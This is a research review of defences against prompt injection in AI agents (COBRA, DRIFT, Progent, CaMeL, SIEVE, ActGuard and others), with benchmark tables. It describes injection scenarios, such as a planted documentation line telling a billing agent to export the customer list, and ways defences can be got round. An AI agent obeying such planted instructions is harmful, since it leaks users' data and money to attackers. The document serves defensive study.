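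Nine months later, a group with four of the same members proposed checking what the click causes instead. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, in which the planner writes a program with branches and limits what the agent may do in each one. The limits can cover the websites it contacts, the tools it uses and the values it sends. When a click leads to a web request, a proxy blocks the request if it breaks the current branch's limits. COBRA applies the same limits to tools that websites offer directly to agents.

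COBRA was tested on STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that includes bank transfers and changes to medication doses. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier dual-model agent and 94.4% of the time against a ReAct agent, though the ReAct agent ran on a model with only seven billion parameters. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on tasks without an attack.

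The zero needs qualification because Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment. If these are the limits that COBRA's own planner wrote, a harmful action allowed by an overly loose limit wouldn't count. Their attacker also can't see the plan or adapt to it, whereas Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan. And COBRA does more to limit what each branch can do than to protect the choice between branches. If a program approves a loan when the applicant's documents look complete and rejects it otherwise, both outcomes are within the limits, so a forged document can still determine which one occurs.

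SPA is stricter about such choices. It labels every action inside a branch as no more trustworthy than the condition that led there. If a loan approval tool required trusted input, this rule would stop a stranger's document from triggering an approval, even when the document was genuine.

COBRA has the user approve each tool description and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If the tool's owner later changes the description, the fingerprint no longer matches, and COBRA stops until the user approves the new version. This catches malicious changes to a description that was harmless when the user approved it. It doesn't help if the user approved a description that was already malicious. ACE's planner avoids that problem by never reading the descriptions.

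Limits on branches would partly solve the billing agent's problem. Its planner could write a branch for a failed request that looks up the new address in the documentation, and restrict that branch to the billing provider's domain. A planted instruction to export the customer list would have no effect, because the program contains no such step, and a false address on an outside server would fail the domain check. The check would also block the real new endpoint if the provider had moved it to another domain, because COBRA doesn't let anything the agent reads during a task extend the list of permitted domains.

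## AgentDyn: tasks that cannot be planned in advance

How much an agent loses by keeping to a fixed plan depends on how often its tasks turn out differently from what the planner expected. This rarely happens in AgentDojo, the usual test for fixed plans. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 tasks out of 97 that require the agent to work out new steps partway through. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the agent can foresee both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. The figure from Xiang and colleagues doesn't independently confirm this count, because they took it from the AgentDyn team and the two papers share an author.

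If the count is right, being unable to replan lowers an agent's score on AgentDojo by at most about 6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also object that AgentDojo's emails, files and web pages rarely contain instructions that help with the task. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring every instruction in them. The billing agent, which depends on the provider's instructions, would fail under such a defence.

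### How the benchmark works

AgentDyn appeared in February 2026 and was later revised. It has 60 handwritten tasks in three suites of 20: shopping, managing GitHub repositories, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to plan as it goes and to read at least one helpful third-party instruction to finish. There are also 28 injection tasks, each a goal that an attacker might have. Pairing every user task with each of the 9 or 10 injection tasks in its suite gives 560 attack cases.

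AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. (The averages for AgentDyn's three suites imply 7.3 steps rather than 7.1.) The environment also responds to the agent's actions. For example, if the agent fills in a form to request an invoice, an email with the invoice attached arrives in the inbox.

Li and colleagues tried to plant text where a real outsider could put it. On a web page, they used an advertising banner instead of the owner's own text. They criticise AgentDojo for planting an injection in the main text of a harmless person's website, where an agent can't tell whether the owner wrote it.

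### Buying something and saving the invoice

The following purchase combines situations that the paper lists for the shopping suite. A user asks the agent to buy a product and save the invoice. The agent finds the product, puts it in the basket and checks out. The shop replies that the user must first verify her account with a one-time code, which it has emailed to her. The agent now has to open the inbox, which the user never mentioned, find the code and enter it. If the payment exceeds $500, the bank asks for a code too. The shop then reports that it has emailed the invoice, so the agent returns to the inbox, downloads the attachment and saves it.

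Suppose one of the web pages the agent visits has an advertisement containing an attacker's instruction. Both the advertisement and the shop's notice tell the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. The agent has to distinguish them by where they appear and whether they help with the purchase.

Some of the helpful instructions would worry a careful person. In one scenario, a friend called Bob emails the user about a website that gives discount coupons to anyone who enters their shopping account's email address. In another, Alice sends her username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through her account. It would be sensible for an assistant to stop and check either message, but the benchmark would count this as a failure if the task depended on the message. Fetching one-time passwords is similarly questionable, because shops send them to confirm that the account holder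 approves, and an agent that fetches the code by itself defeats that purpose.

### What the defences cost

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user instead of instructions in data.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
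|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Sandwiching | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% |
| Spotlighting (marking tool outputs as data) | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Tool Filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
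| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |

With GPT-4o, no defence kept the attack success rate below 5% while letting the agent complete more than 30% of the tasks. The defences reduced utility for different reasons.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and runs it unchanged. In the purchase above, a program with no step for opening the inbox would fail when the shop asked for a code. Tool Filter has the model choose the relevant tools at the start and removes the others. It tends to remove tools that become essential later, such as the mailbox here, because the request gives no sign that the agent will need them.

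Progent and DRIFT can both adapt during a task. Progent revises its rules about which tools the agent may use, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble setting the right permissions among the 27 to 39 tools in each suite. The errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT can approve departures from its first plan, which probably explains why it completed 18 tasks when CaMeL completed none. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining losses to the constraints it derives from that plan.

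The detectors fail for another reason. PIGuard and ProtectAI often flag helpful instructions as injections. PromptGuard2 lets most of them through, but when it detects an injection, it discards the whole tool output, including information the task needs. The agent's utility therefore falls by two thirds under attack, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeed.

Sandwiching leaves the agent free to replan, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce utility. The apparent gain of 10 percentage points is 6 tasks out of 60, and it doesn't appear with the other main models. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the same number of tasks with and without sandwiching, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two fewer with it.

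Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, but its utility is hard to interpret. The Llama model it was trained from completed only 10% of the tasks, and training a model to resist injections wouldn't normally raise that to 55%. Perhaps the training also taught the model to use tools better. The original model's attack success rate was 11.91%, which is probably low partly because a model that has trouble completing the user's task also has trouble completing the attacker's. Utility also depends on model size. The version with 8 billion parameters completed 5% of the tasks, and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 10% for a different security-trained model of that size.

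### Newer models

The appendix contains results for models released in 2025. Each cell gives utility without attack, then the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.67% / 4.96% | 65.00% / 0.37% | 71.67% / 0.87% |
| Sandwiching | 58.33% / 1.20% | 73.33% / 0.37% | 70.00% / 0.37% |
| Progent | 15.00% / 1.22% | 23.33% / 0.00% | 16.67% / 0.19% |
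| DRIFT | 1.67% / 0.00% | 10.00% / 0.00% | 28.33% / 0.19% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate is already under 1% without DRIFT. Adding DRIFT lowers it further but also reduces utility by 43 percentage points. Few developers would accept that trade-off if they expected no worse attacks than these.

But the attacks are weak, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The default attack puts the attacker's instruction in a standard message labelled as important, and newer models have probably seen this template in training. When the researchers tailored attacks to the scenarios, the success rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0% against Claude and from 0.4% to 2.1% against GPT-5-mini. The rate against GPT-5.1 hardly changed, at 5.6%. In AgentLAB, many-turn task injection succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 21.5% of cases, although the tasks were different.

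It is also odd that DRIFT completed only one task with GPT-5.1, when it completed 18 with the older GPT-4o. Such a steep drop on a stronger model seems more likely to come from a mismatch between DRIFT's prompts and the model than from restricting the plan.

### Repeating the tests

Hao Li, the lead author of AgentDyn, also led the work on DRIFT and PIGuard. On the four main models, including GPT-4o, DRIFT had the highest utility of the four defences that control the agent's actions from outside the model. But Progent beat it on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, and PIGuard did badly, so the benchmark doesn't uniformly favour his work.

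*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with AgentDyn, has since repeated many of the tests with GPT-4o-mini and got close to the original results for that model. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks, Progent completed 3 (4 in the original) and DRIFT completed 9 (11 in the original). Repeating the user's prompt lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 32% (50% to 34% in the original).

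The results with a second model, Qwen3.5-35B, are less consistent. DRIFT completed no tasks, and attacks succeeded in 91% of cases with Progent but only 32% with no defence. A system that restricts tools shouldn't make an agent so much easier to hijack, so a fault in the setup seems more likely than a real effect.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentDojo and AgentDyn on three newer models (MiMo V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2). Its lead author is a different Li, but it shares an author with AgentDyn and DRIFT. The table shows the averages.

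| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 73.3% | 12.8% |
| CaMeL | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 74.6% | 38.9% | 1.6% |
| Progent | 75.3% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Without a defence, these models did about equally well on both benchmarks, so AgentDyn's tasks weren't harder for them. The steep falls for the three older defences therefore come from how those defences handle the tasks.

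At least against the standard attacks, the last row also contradicts the original paper's suggestion that almost no existing defence is ready for real use. EvoSafeHarness came from an automated search in which a model writes, tests and revises the policy and code that surround an agent. The researchers ran this search on AgentDojo and applied the result to AgentDyn unchanged. It still needs to be tested against stronger attacks on AgentDyn. On a different benchmark, for which the researchers built a separate version, an attacker who revised the text after each failure raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 17.9% over 16 attempts.

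Wang and colleagues used a similar search. With the resulting defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 28 tasks, one more than with their starting setup, and attacks succeeded in 3.0% of cases. They ran the search on AgentDyn itself, so the defence may be partly tailored to the benchmark. It also worked with Qwen3.5, reducing the attack success rate from 32.1% to 0.9% while completed tasks fell from 41 to 39, but this test used the same tasks.

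### What CaMeL's zero measures

CaMeL's score of zero may be due at least partly to something other than its lack of replanning, so it isn't conclusive evidence that an agent must replan to do open-ended work.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, points to one of them. CaMeL's planner has to write code to read a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output. AgentDojo's default tool descriptions don't specify formats, and the researchers had to add them before CaMeL achieved reasonable utility, as CaMeL's original developers had also done. The researchers consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools. If AgentDyn's tool descriptions lacked formats too, some of CaMeL's failures were due to missing documentation.

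CaMeL also needs security policies written for each suite. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn tests in *AutoDojo* because it would have required so many policies.

Wang and colleagues' tests help separate these causes because they also include 28 validation tasks, which are probably AgentDyn's 28 injection tasks given to the agent as ordinary requests. CaMeL completed 13 of them with either model, so a broken installation alone doesn't explain its zero on the main tasks. But GPT-4o-mini completed all 28 without CaMeL. If these requests are as simple as Li and colleagues meant the injection tasks to be, CaMeL fails many tasks that need no replanning. The AgentDojo results also suggest this, since CaMeL's utility there was about 30 points below the undefended average, although only 6% of the tasks need a new plan.

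### How much of an agent's work looks like this

Li and colleagues chose every task in AgentDyn because it needs replanning, while almost none of AgentDojo's tasks do. A real agent's work is presumably a mix of the two kinds. If a fifth of its tasks resembled AgentDyn's and the rest AgentDojo's, the averages above imply that an agent using DRIFT would complete about 67% of them, compared with 72% for an undefended agent. With an even split, the agent using DRIFT would complete about 57%, and the undefended agent would still complete 72%. The papers don't measure what proportion of real tasks need replanning, which surely differs between a payroll assistant and a programming assistant.

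Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user's request specifies. In 18 tasks, the request specifies the action and all its details. In 30, it specifies the action but leaves some details, such as an amount or a recipient, to outside content. In the remaining 12, even the action depends on outside content, as when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email. A planner could handle some of the first group by writing branches for common obstacles, such as a request for a code, but it can't plan the steps for John's email before reading it.

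In the GitHub and shopping suites, the attack success rate reached 77.8% on tasks that leave the action open but never exceeded 25.4% on fully specified ones, whatever the defence. But the shopping figure comes from a single user task with nine attack cases, and the daily-life suite shows no such pattern. Ma and colleagues also found that adapting attacks to the defence roughly doubled their success rate against DRIFT on AgentDyn, though it stayed below 8%.

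Longer tasks weren't always more vulnerable. With undefended GPT-4o under attack, utility fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks of more than ten steps, but the attack success rate peaked at around six steps. This doesn't show that additional steps beyond six reduce the risk, because the suites differ in more than length. Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of daily-life cases but only 25.0% of shopping cases, and the shopping tasks are about three steps longer on average.

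All these results come from agents working unattended. In early runs, agents often stopped to ask the user when they met an unexpected step, so Li and colleagues told them to complete all tasks without asking for confirmation. The instruction makes automated testing possible, but it prevents CaMeL and similar systems from checking with the user when a value looks suspicious. It may also have made the undefended agents easier to hijack.

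### How often to replan: an illustration

AgentDyn shows that an agent can fail a task by following an outdated plan, but the attack results show that replanning can let injected content hijack the agent's goal. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how a designer might balance these risks.

Suppose an agent replans every $k$ steps. Let $s$ be the extra cost per step for each step of the plan's age, $q$ the chance that a single replan lets an attacker hijack the agent, and $H$ the loss from a hijack, in the same units as $s$. The plan's age averages about $k/2$, and the agent replans $1/k$ times per step, so the cost per step is

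$$C(k)=\frac{sk}{2}+\frac{qH}{k}.$$

The first term grows as the agent waits longer, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s/2=qH/k^2$, so the best interval is

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2qH}{s}}.$$

With $s=1$, $q=0.01$ and $H=800$, the best interval is 4 steps. If a defence cuts $q$ to 0.0005, the formula gives 0.89 steps. An agent can't replan more than once per step, so the best interval is then 1 step.

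| Steps between replans | Cost per step, $q=0.01$ | Cost per step, $q=0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

If the interval must be a whole number of steps, replanning at every step is best whenever $qH$ is less than $s$, which in this example means $q$ is below 0.125%. Above that point, the best interval depends on a square root, so making hijacks four times less likely only halves it.

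AgentDyn's attack success rates show that the best replanning interval depends heavily on the model and the attacker. If we spread the rate for each undefended agent evenly over 7.1 steps and treat each step as a replan, $q$ is about 6.5% for GPT-4o and 0.12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the same $s$ and $H$, GPT-4o should replan about every ten steps. The average task is shorter than that, so it should usually plan only once. Claude should replan at every step, but its best interval rises to three steps under the stronger attacks, which succeeded in 3.0% of cases.

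In the model, the harm from following a stale plan grows steadily with the plan's age. CaMeL's results suggest that this is often wrong, since a fixed plan can work until the shop requires a code and be useless afterwards. The advice that GPT-4o should plan once is therefore doubtful for AgentDyn's tasks.

It also assumes that every replan carries the same independent risk. Earlier results with repeated attacks suggest that later attempts add less risk than independence predicts, which would favour more frequent replanning. The model assumes that replanning has no overhead, that injected text can do harm only through a new plan, and that every hijack does equal damage. The last assumption is unrealistic, because a hijack does more damage when the agent can make payments than when it can only read product pages.

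A fixed interval is also a crude rule. The billing agent has no reason to replan until the endpoint returns an error, and then it should replan immediately. Replanning only after errors reduces the number of risky occasions, but it works only if a stale or incomplete plan produces an error. *Kaer* (2026), a multi-agent system, replans only when a subtask fails. In some of its test tasks, the first plan left out data sources that the agents needed to read, but every subtask still reported success, so the system never replanned. Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that reads all the agents' replies, completed most of these tasks.

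## Checking each new plan against the original request

An agent that replans only after an error gives an attacker fewer openings, but it still replans with outside text in its context. Several research groups have tried to make this safer by adding a separate check. The agent reads tool outputs and works out new subgoals, and the check compares the result with a plan, a policy or a statement of intent, usually one that a model derived from the user's request before it read anything else.

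Let $r$ be that reference and $a_t$ the action that the agent proposes after reading the tool outputs $o_1, \ldots, o_t$. The system carries out the action only if

$$V(g, r, a_t, z_t) = \text{pass},$$

where $V$ is the checker, $g$ is the user's goal and $z_t$ is anything else the checker reads. An attacker can't alter $g$, and can't alter $r$ if the system wrote it before reading outside content. If $z_t$ includes tool outputs, though, the attacker writes part of the checker's input. Even an empty $z_t$ doesn't shut the attacker out completely, because the agent chose $a_t$ after reading the planted text and may have copied some of it into the action, for instance into the body of an email.

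### How DRIFT decides whether to allow a departure

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three components, each of which relies on a language model.

Before the agent calls any tool, the secure planner breaks the user's request into subtasks and lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete them. For each call, it also writes a checklist of the required parameters and the earlier results they depend on. The checklist is needed because some attacks change the parameters without changing the sequence. For example, if the user wants a flight from Paris to London and planted text leads the agent to book one from London to New York, the agent still uses the right tool at the right time.

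The dynamic validator compares each proposed call with the sequence and the checklist, and lets a matching call through. If the call departs from the sequence, a model classifies the tool by its description. Fetching an inbox counts as "read", changing a user's profile as "write", and sending an email as "execute", because it affects a third party. The validator allows any departure classed as "read". For the other two classes, a model uses the user's request, the original sequence and the sequence so far to judge whether the agent is still working toward the user's task. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan and the checklist; otherwise, it asks the user for approval. No user was present in Li and colleagues' tests, so a request for approval had the same effect as a refusal.

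The injection isolator reads each new tool output alongside the user's request and lists any instructions that conflict with the request. Ordinary software masks those instructions before the output enters the agent's context. The isolator is the only defence against attacks that don't change the agent's tool calls. In one example, text planted among hotel reviews changes the agent's final answer, but the tool calls are still correct, so the validator doesn't flag anything.

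### One legitimate and one injected departure

For example, the billing agent's user wants a chart of last week's sales, and the planner might list two calls, one to request the invoices and one to draw the chart. The first call fails because the provider has retired the endpoint. The agent then proposes to open the provider's documentation. This step isn't in the sequence, but the validator allows it because it only reads data.

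The page contains the new address and the planted line that presents exporting the customer list as a step in the migration. The isolator should leave the address, which helps with the user's request, and mask the planted line. The agent then fetches the invoices from the new address and proposes to edit the code that reads the reply. Editing is a write, so the validator's model has to judge it. The model receives the request for a chart and the sequence of fetching data, reading documentation, fetching data again and editing code, and it should approve the edit.

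Now suppose the isolator misclassifies the export as ordinary migration advice and leaves it in. The agent then proposes to upload the customer list to an outside server, which counts as "execute". The validator's model receives a request for a sales chart followed by an upload that has nothing to do with charts, and should reject the upload. It doesn't receive the page's explanation of why the upload is necessary, because the prompt that Li and colleagues print for this step includes no tool outputs.

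The same restriction makes some legitimate departures hard to judge. If the provider really did require customers to register before using the new endpoint, the validator would see the registration but not the reason for it. Approving reads automatically can also leak data, because a request to a web server can carry information in its URL. An agent may give an attacker part of the customer list just by opening the attacker's page.

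### The price of letting the agent depart from its plan

Li and colleagues tested the components on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, adding them one at a time.

| Version | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner, with no departures allowed | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
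| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The second and third rows come close to the experiment missing from the earlier studies, because they use the same model, tasks and attack and differ only in the agent's freedom to leave its plan. Letting the agent leave its plan restored about 15 percentage points of utility but raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.4%. A fixed plan did about as well as an adjustable one on tasks of one or two tool calls, but its task success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more.

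The isolator more than made up for the added risk. Alone, it let through about 29% of the attacks that succeed against an undefended agent (9.0 out of 30.7), while the planner and validator together let through about 18%. If the isolator failed independently of the other two, about 1.6% of all attacks should get past all three, close to the measured 1.4%. This supports using several layers, but only against these attack texts, which weren't written to beat the combined defenses.

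The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because the runs probably used different versions of one of AgentDojo's four suites. In that suite, the undefended rates match whole numbers of cases out of 240, while the rates for full DRIFT match whole numbers out of 560. The effect on GPT-4o is too large for this difference to explain. DRIFT cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 51.7% to 1.7%, and utility without attack stayed at about 71%.

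DRIFT also has some success when the request doesn't fully specify the task. Li and colleagues picked out six such tasks from AgentDojo, such as carrying out the actions in a particular email. With GPT-4o-mini, the undefended agent completed 25.7% of them, DRIFT 17.8% and CaMeL none. DRIFT reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn.

### Progent and the approval of new permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's actions against a set of permissions instead of an expected sequence. A model reads the user's request and the available tools, then writes a policy whose rules allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. Ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an error message that gives the reason, restates the user's task and suggests trying something else.

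Shi and colleagues use an example to explain why the policy has to change during a task. A user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission for three more tools. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent receives both the genuine reason for using Slack and the false reason for sending an email as text in a tool output.

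Progent updates its policy in two stages. A model first decides, without seeing the result of the latest call, whether that call might justify a new policy. If so, a model reads the result and writes the new policy, so text planted in the result can influence the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text may loosen the rules, though it apparently addresses an earlier version of Progent.

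The current version limits the damage with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical formula holds in every possible case. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. As a result, a misled model can't give the agent new permissions by itself.

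The solver can prove whether a new policy expands the agent's permissions, but not whether an expansion is appropriate. Permission to post on Slack and permission to email a stranger both count as expansions, so someone still has to judge which is appropriate. A narrower policy can also help an attacker. In the example, Progent first allows Slack messages to anyone, then limits them to the user's own account once a tool has returned the account's name. If planted text supplied the attacker's account instead, the solver would accept the change as a narrowing, and the agent could send Slack messages only to the attacker.

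With GPT-4o writing the policies and running the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every policy expansion in this test, to imitate a careless user. The solver's decisions therefore did not block anything, and the 1.0% measures how well the model writes policies. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings. Human review reduced the rate to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address.

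Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check. But few AgentDojo tasks need unplanned steps. Expansions would presumably make up a larger share of updates on AgentDyn, where Progent completed under 7% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

Progent also depends more on the strength of its model than DRIFT does, at least in tests by DRIFT's developers. On AgentDojo, the two systems had similar attack success rates with GPT-4o (2.2% for Progent and 1.7% for DRIFT), but with GPT-4o-mini, Progent's rate rose to 9.4% while DRIFT's was 1.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a new policy is an open-ended task, whereas DRIFT's model only has to classify a tool and answer a yes-or-no question.

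### Stricter references: IPIGuard and PlanGuard

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws up a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. An arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result, and the planner marks any value it can't know yet as unknown. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in the unknown values from the results.

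IPIGuard lets the agent add calls to this graph only if they read data without changing anything. The billing agent could open the documentation and fetch data from the new endpoint, but it couldn't edit its code unless the planner had foreseen the edit. An and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that users shouldn't ask an agent to read a to-do list and pay whatever bills it mentions, because such a request makes a planted instruction look like part of the user's own goal.

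An attacker may also target a tool that is already in the graph. If the user wants to pay an invoice and the attacker plants an instruction to transfer money to another account, the agent only has to fill in the wrong account number for the attack to work. IPIGuard counters this with simulated replies. While the model fills in the unknown values, it lists any instructions it has found as separate new calls. IPIGuard doesn't run these calls, but inserts a reply as if it had. Because the planted instruction then appears finished, the model is more likely to fill in the payment as the user intended.

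In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a graph with neither feature had 52.6% utility without attack and a 3.2% attack success rate. Allowing extra reads raised utility to 64.9% and attack success to 4.8%, a trade-off similar to DRIFT's. Adding simulated replies then lowered attack success to 0.6% and raised utility to 69.1%. An and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success from extra reads to harmless behaviour that the benchmark counts as an attack, such as visiting a website that the attacker named. But whether a visit is harmless depends on what the address contains.

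*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) pairs an ordinary agent with a separate planner that receives the user's request but no outside content. The planner lists the expected actions and their parameters. PlanGuard allows any proposed action that matches the list and blocks any that uses an unlisted tool. If the tool is listed but the parameters differ, a model called the intent verifier checks whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

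Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the InjecAgent benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2. They instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool output, so that its built-in resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. The fixed rules alone also stopped every attack, but they gave false alarms in 27% of cases on one half of the benchmark and 38% on the other. Adding the verifier reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

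The zero is weak evidence that the verifier resists manipulation, because InjecAgent's attacks mostly need a tool that the user's task doesn't, and a list of expected tools blocks those automatically. The list also prevents most replanning. For example, the billing agent couldn't open the documentation unless the planner had listed that action before the endpoint failed. False alarms would also add up in longer tasks. If each of seven checks had an independent 3.28% chance of blocking a legitimate action, about one task in five would have at least one wrongly blocked step.

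### SIEVE and the cases that rules can't settle

Some departures from the original request are too ambiguous for fixed rules. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bill that contains both the genuine account number and planted text asking for an extra "service fee" to be paid to another account. Both payments use the tool the user authorised and take their details from the same document.

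SIEVE also starts with a graph of expected calls. For each parameter, the graph records a fixed value from the request, a particular field in an earlier result, or just an earlier result as a whole. Ordinary software approves a call if it matches exactly one expected step and every parameter has the expected value. Everything else goes to an adjudicator, which calculates

$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{sem}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{causal}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prov}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}}).$$

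The terms stand for the similarity between the user's request and the agent's stated reason, a model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task, the reliability of the source, and the danger of the tool. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between. After blocking an action, it gives the agent a hint that points back to the original task.

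Because of the weights, SIEVE's decision depends almost entirely on $S_{\text{causal}}$, which is produced by a model that reads the task's history, including tool outputs. If the model gives a 0, the other terms can add at most 0.3, so SIEVE blocks the action. If planted text causes the model to give a 1, the total is at least 0.7, so SIEVE can no longer block the action outright, and the action needs only another 0.1 to be approved. $S_{\text{sem}}$ supplies about half of that 0.1 even when the agent's reason has no similarity to the request, because the formula converts zero similarity to 0.5.

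On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE had an attack success rate of 0.34% and a utility of 87.6% without attack. On AgentLure with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the attack success rate was 5.94% and utility was 97.5%. AgentLure's attacks are disguised as evidence relevant to the task. A simulated user, who knew only what the benchmark's user would know, answered the requests for confirmation.

### How ActGuard audits and regenerates an action

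*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with the agent's own prediction instead of a reference made from the request alone. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools it may need next, based on everything it has read so far. If its next action uses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the change instead of blocking the action.

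To do so, it splits the earlier tool outputs into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the action. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, then estimates how much each passage $s$ favours the chosen tool $f$ over the most likely expected tool $f^*$. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score is

$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(f \mid g, H)}{P(f \mid g, H \setminus s)} - \log\frac{P(f^* \mid g, H)}{P(f^* \mid g, H \setminus s)},$$

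where $H$ is the history and $H \setminus s$ is the history without the passage. Suppose the billing agent unexpectedly chooses to upload a file instead of fetching invoices. With the planted line present, the model might give the upload a probability of 60% and the fetch 20%. Without the line, these might change to 5% and 50%. The score is then $\ln 12 - \ln 0.4$, or about 3.4, and ActGuard treats any passage with a score above zero as suspicious.

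If the agent uses an expected tool, ActGuard instead searches for the passages that supplied the action's parameters, such as an email address or a web link. In both cases, a verifier model takes the user's request, the proposed action, the tool outputs and the selected passages, and classifies which passages contain an injection. ActGuard masks those passages, has the agent choose its action again from the cleaned history, and audits the new choice. It allows at most two repairs per action. For the billing agent, this would remove the export instruction but keep the new address on the same page.

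Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn and ran the older defences again for comparison.

| Agent's model | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 6.7% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
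| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Progent | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DRIFT | 18.3% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |

With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard stopped almost all the attacks without reducing the agent's utility, which no defence in the original AgentDyn tests managed. The utility gain on Gemini is harder to credit to ActGuard, because PromptGuard2, which only detects injections, also raised utility when there was no attack, from 5.0% to 26.7%. The undefended agent therefore probably did badly for reasons unrelated to security.

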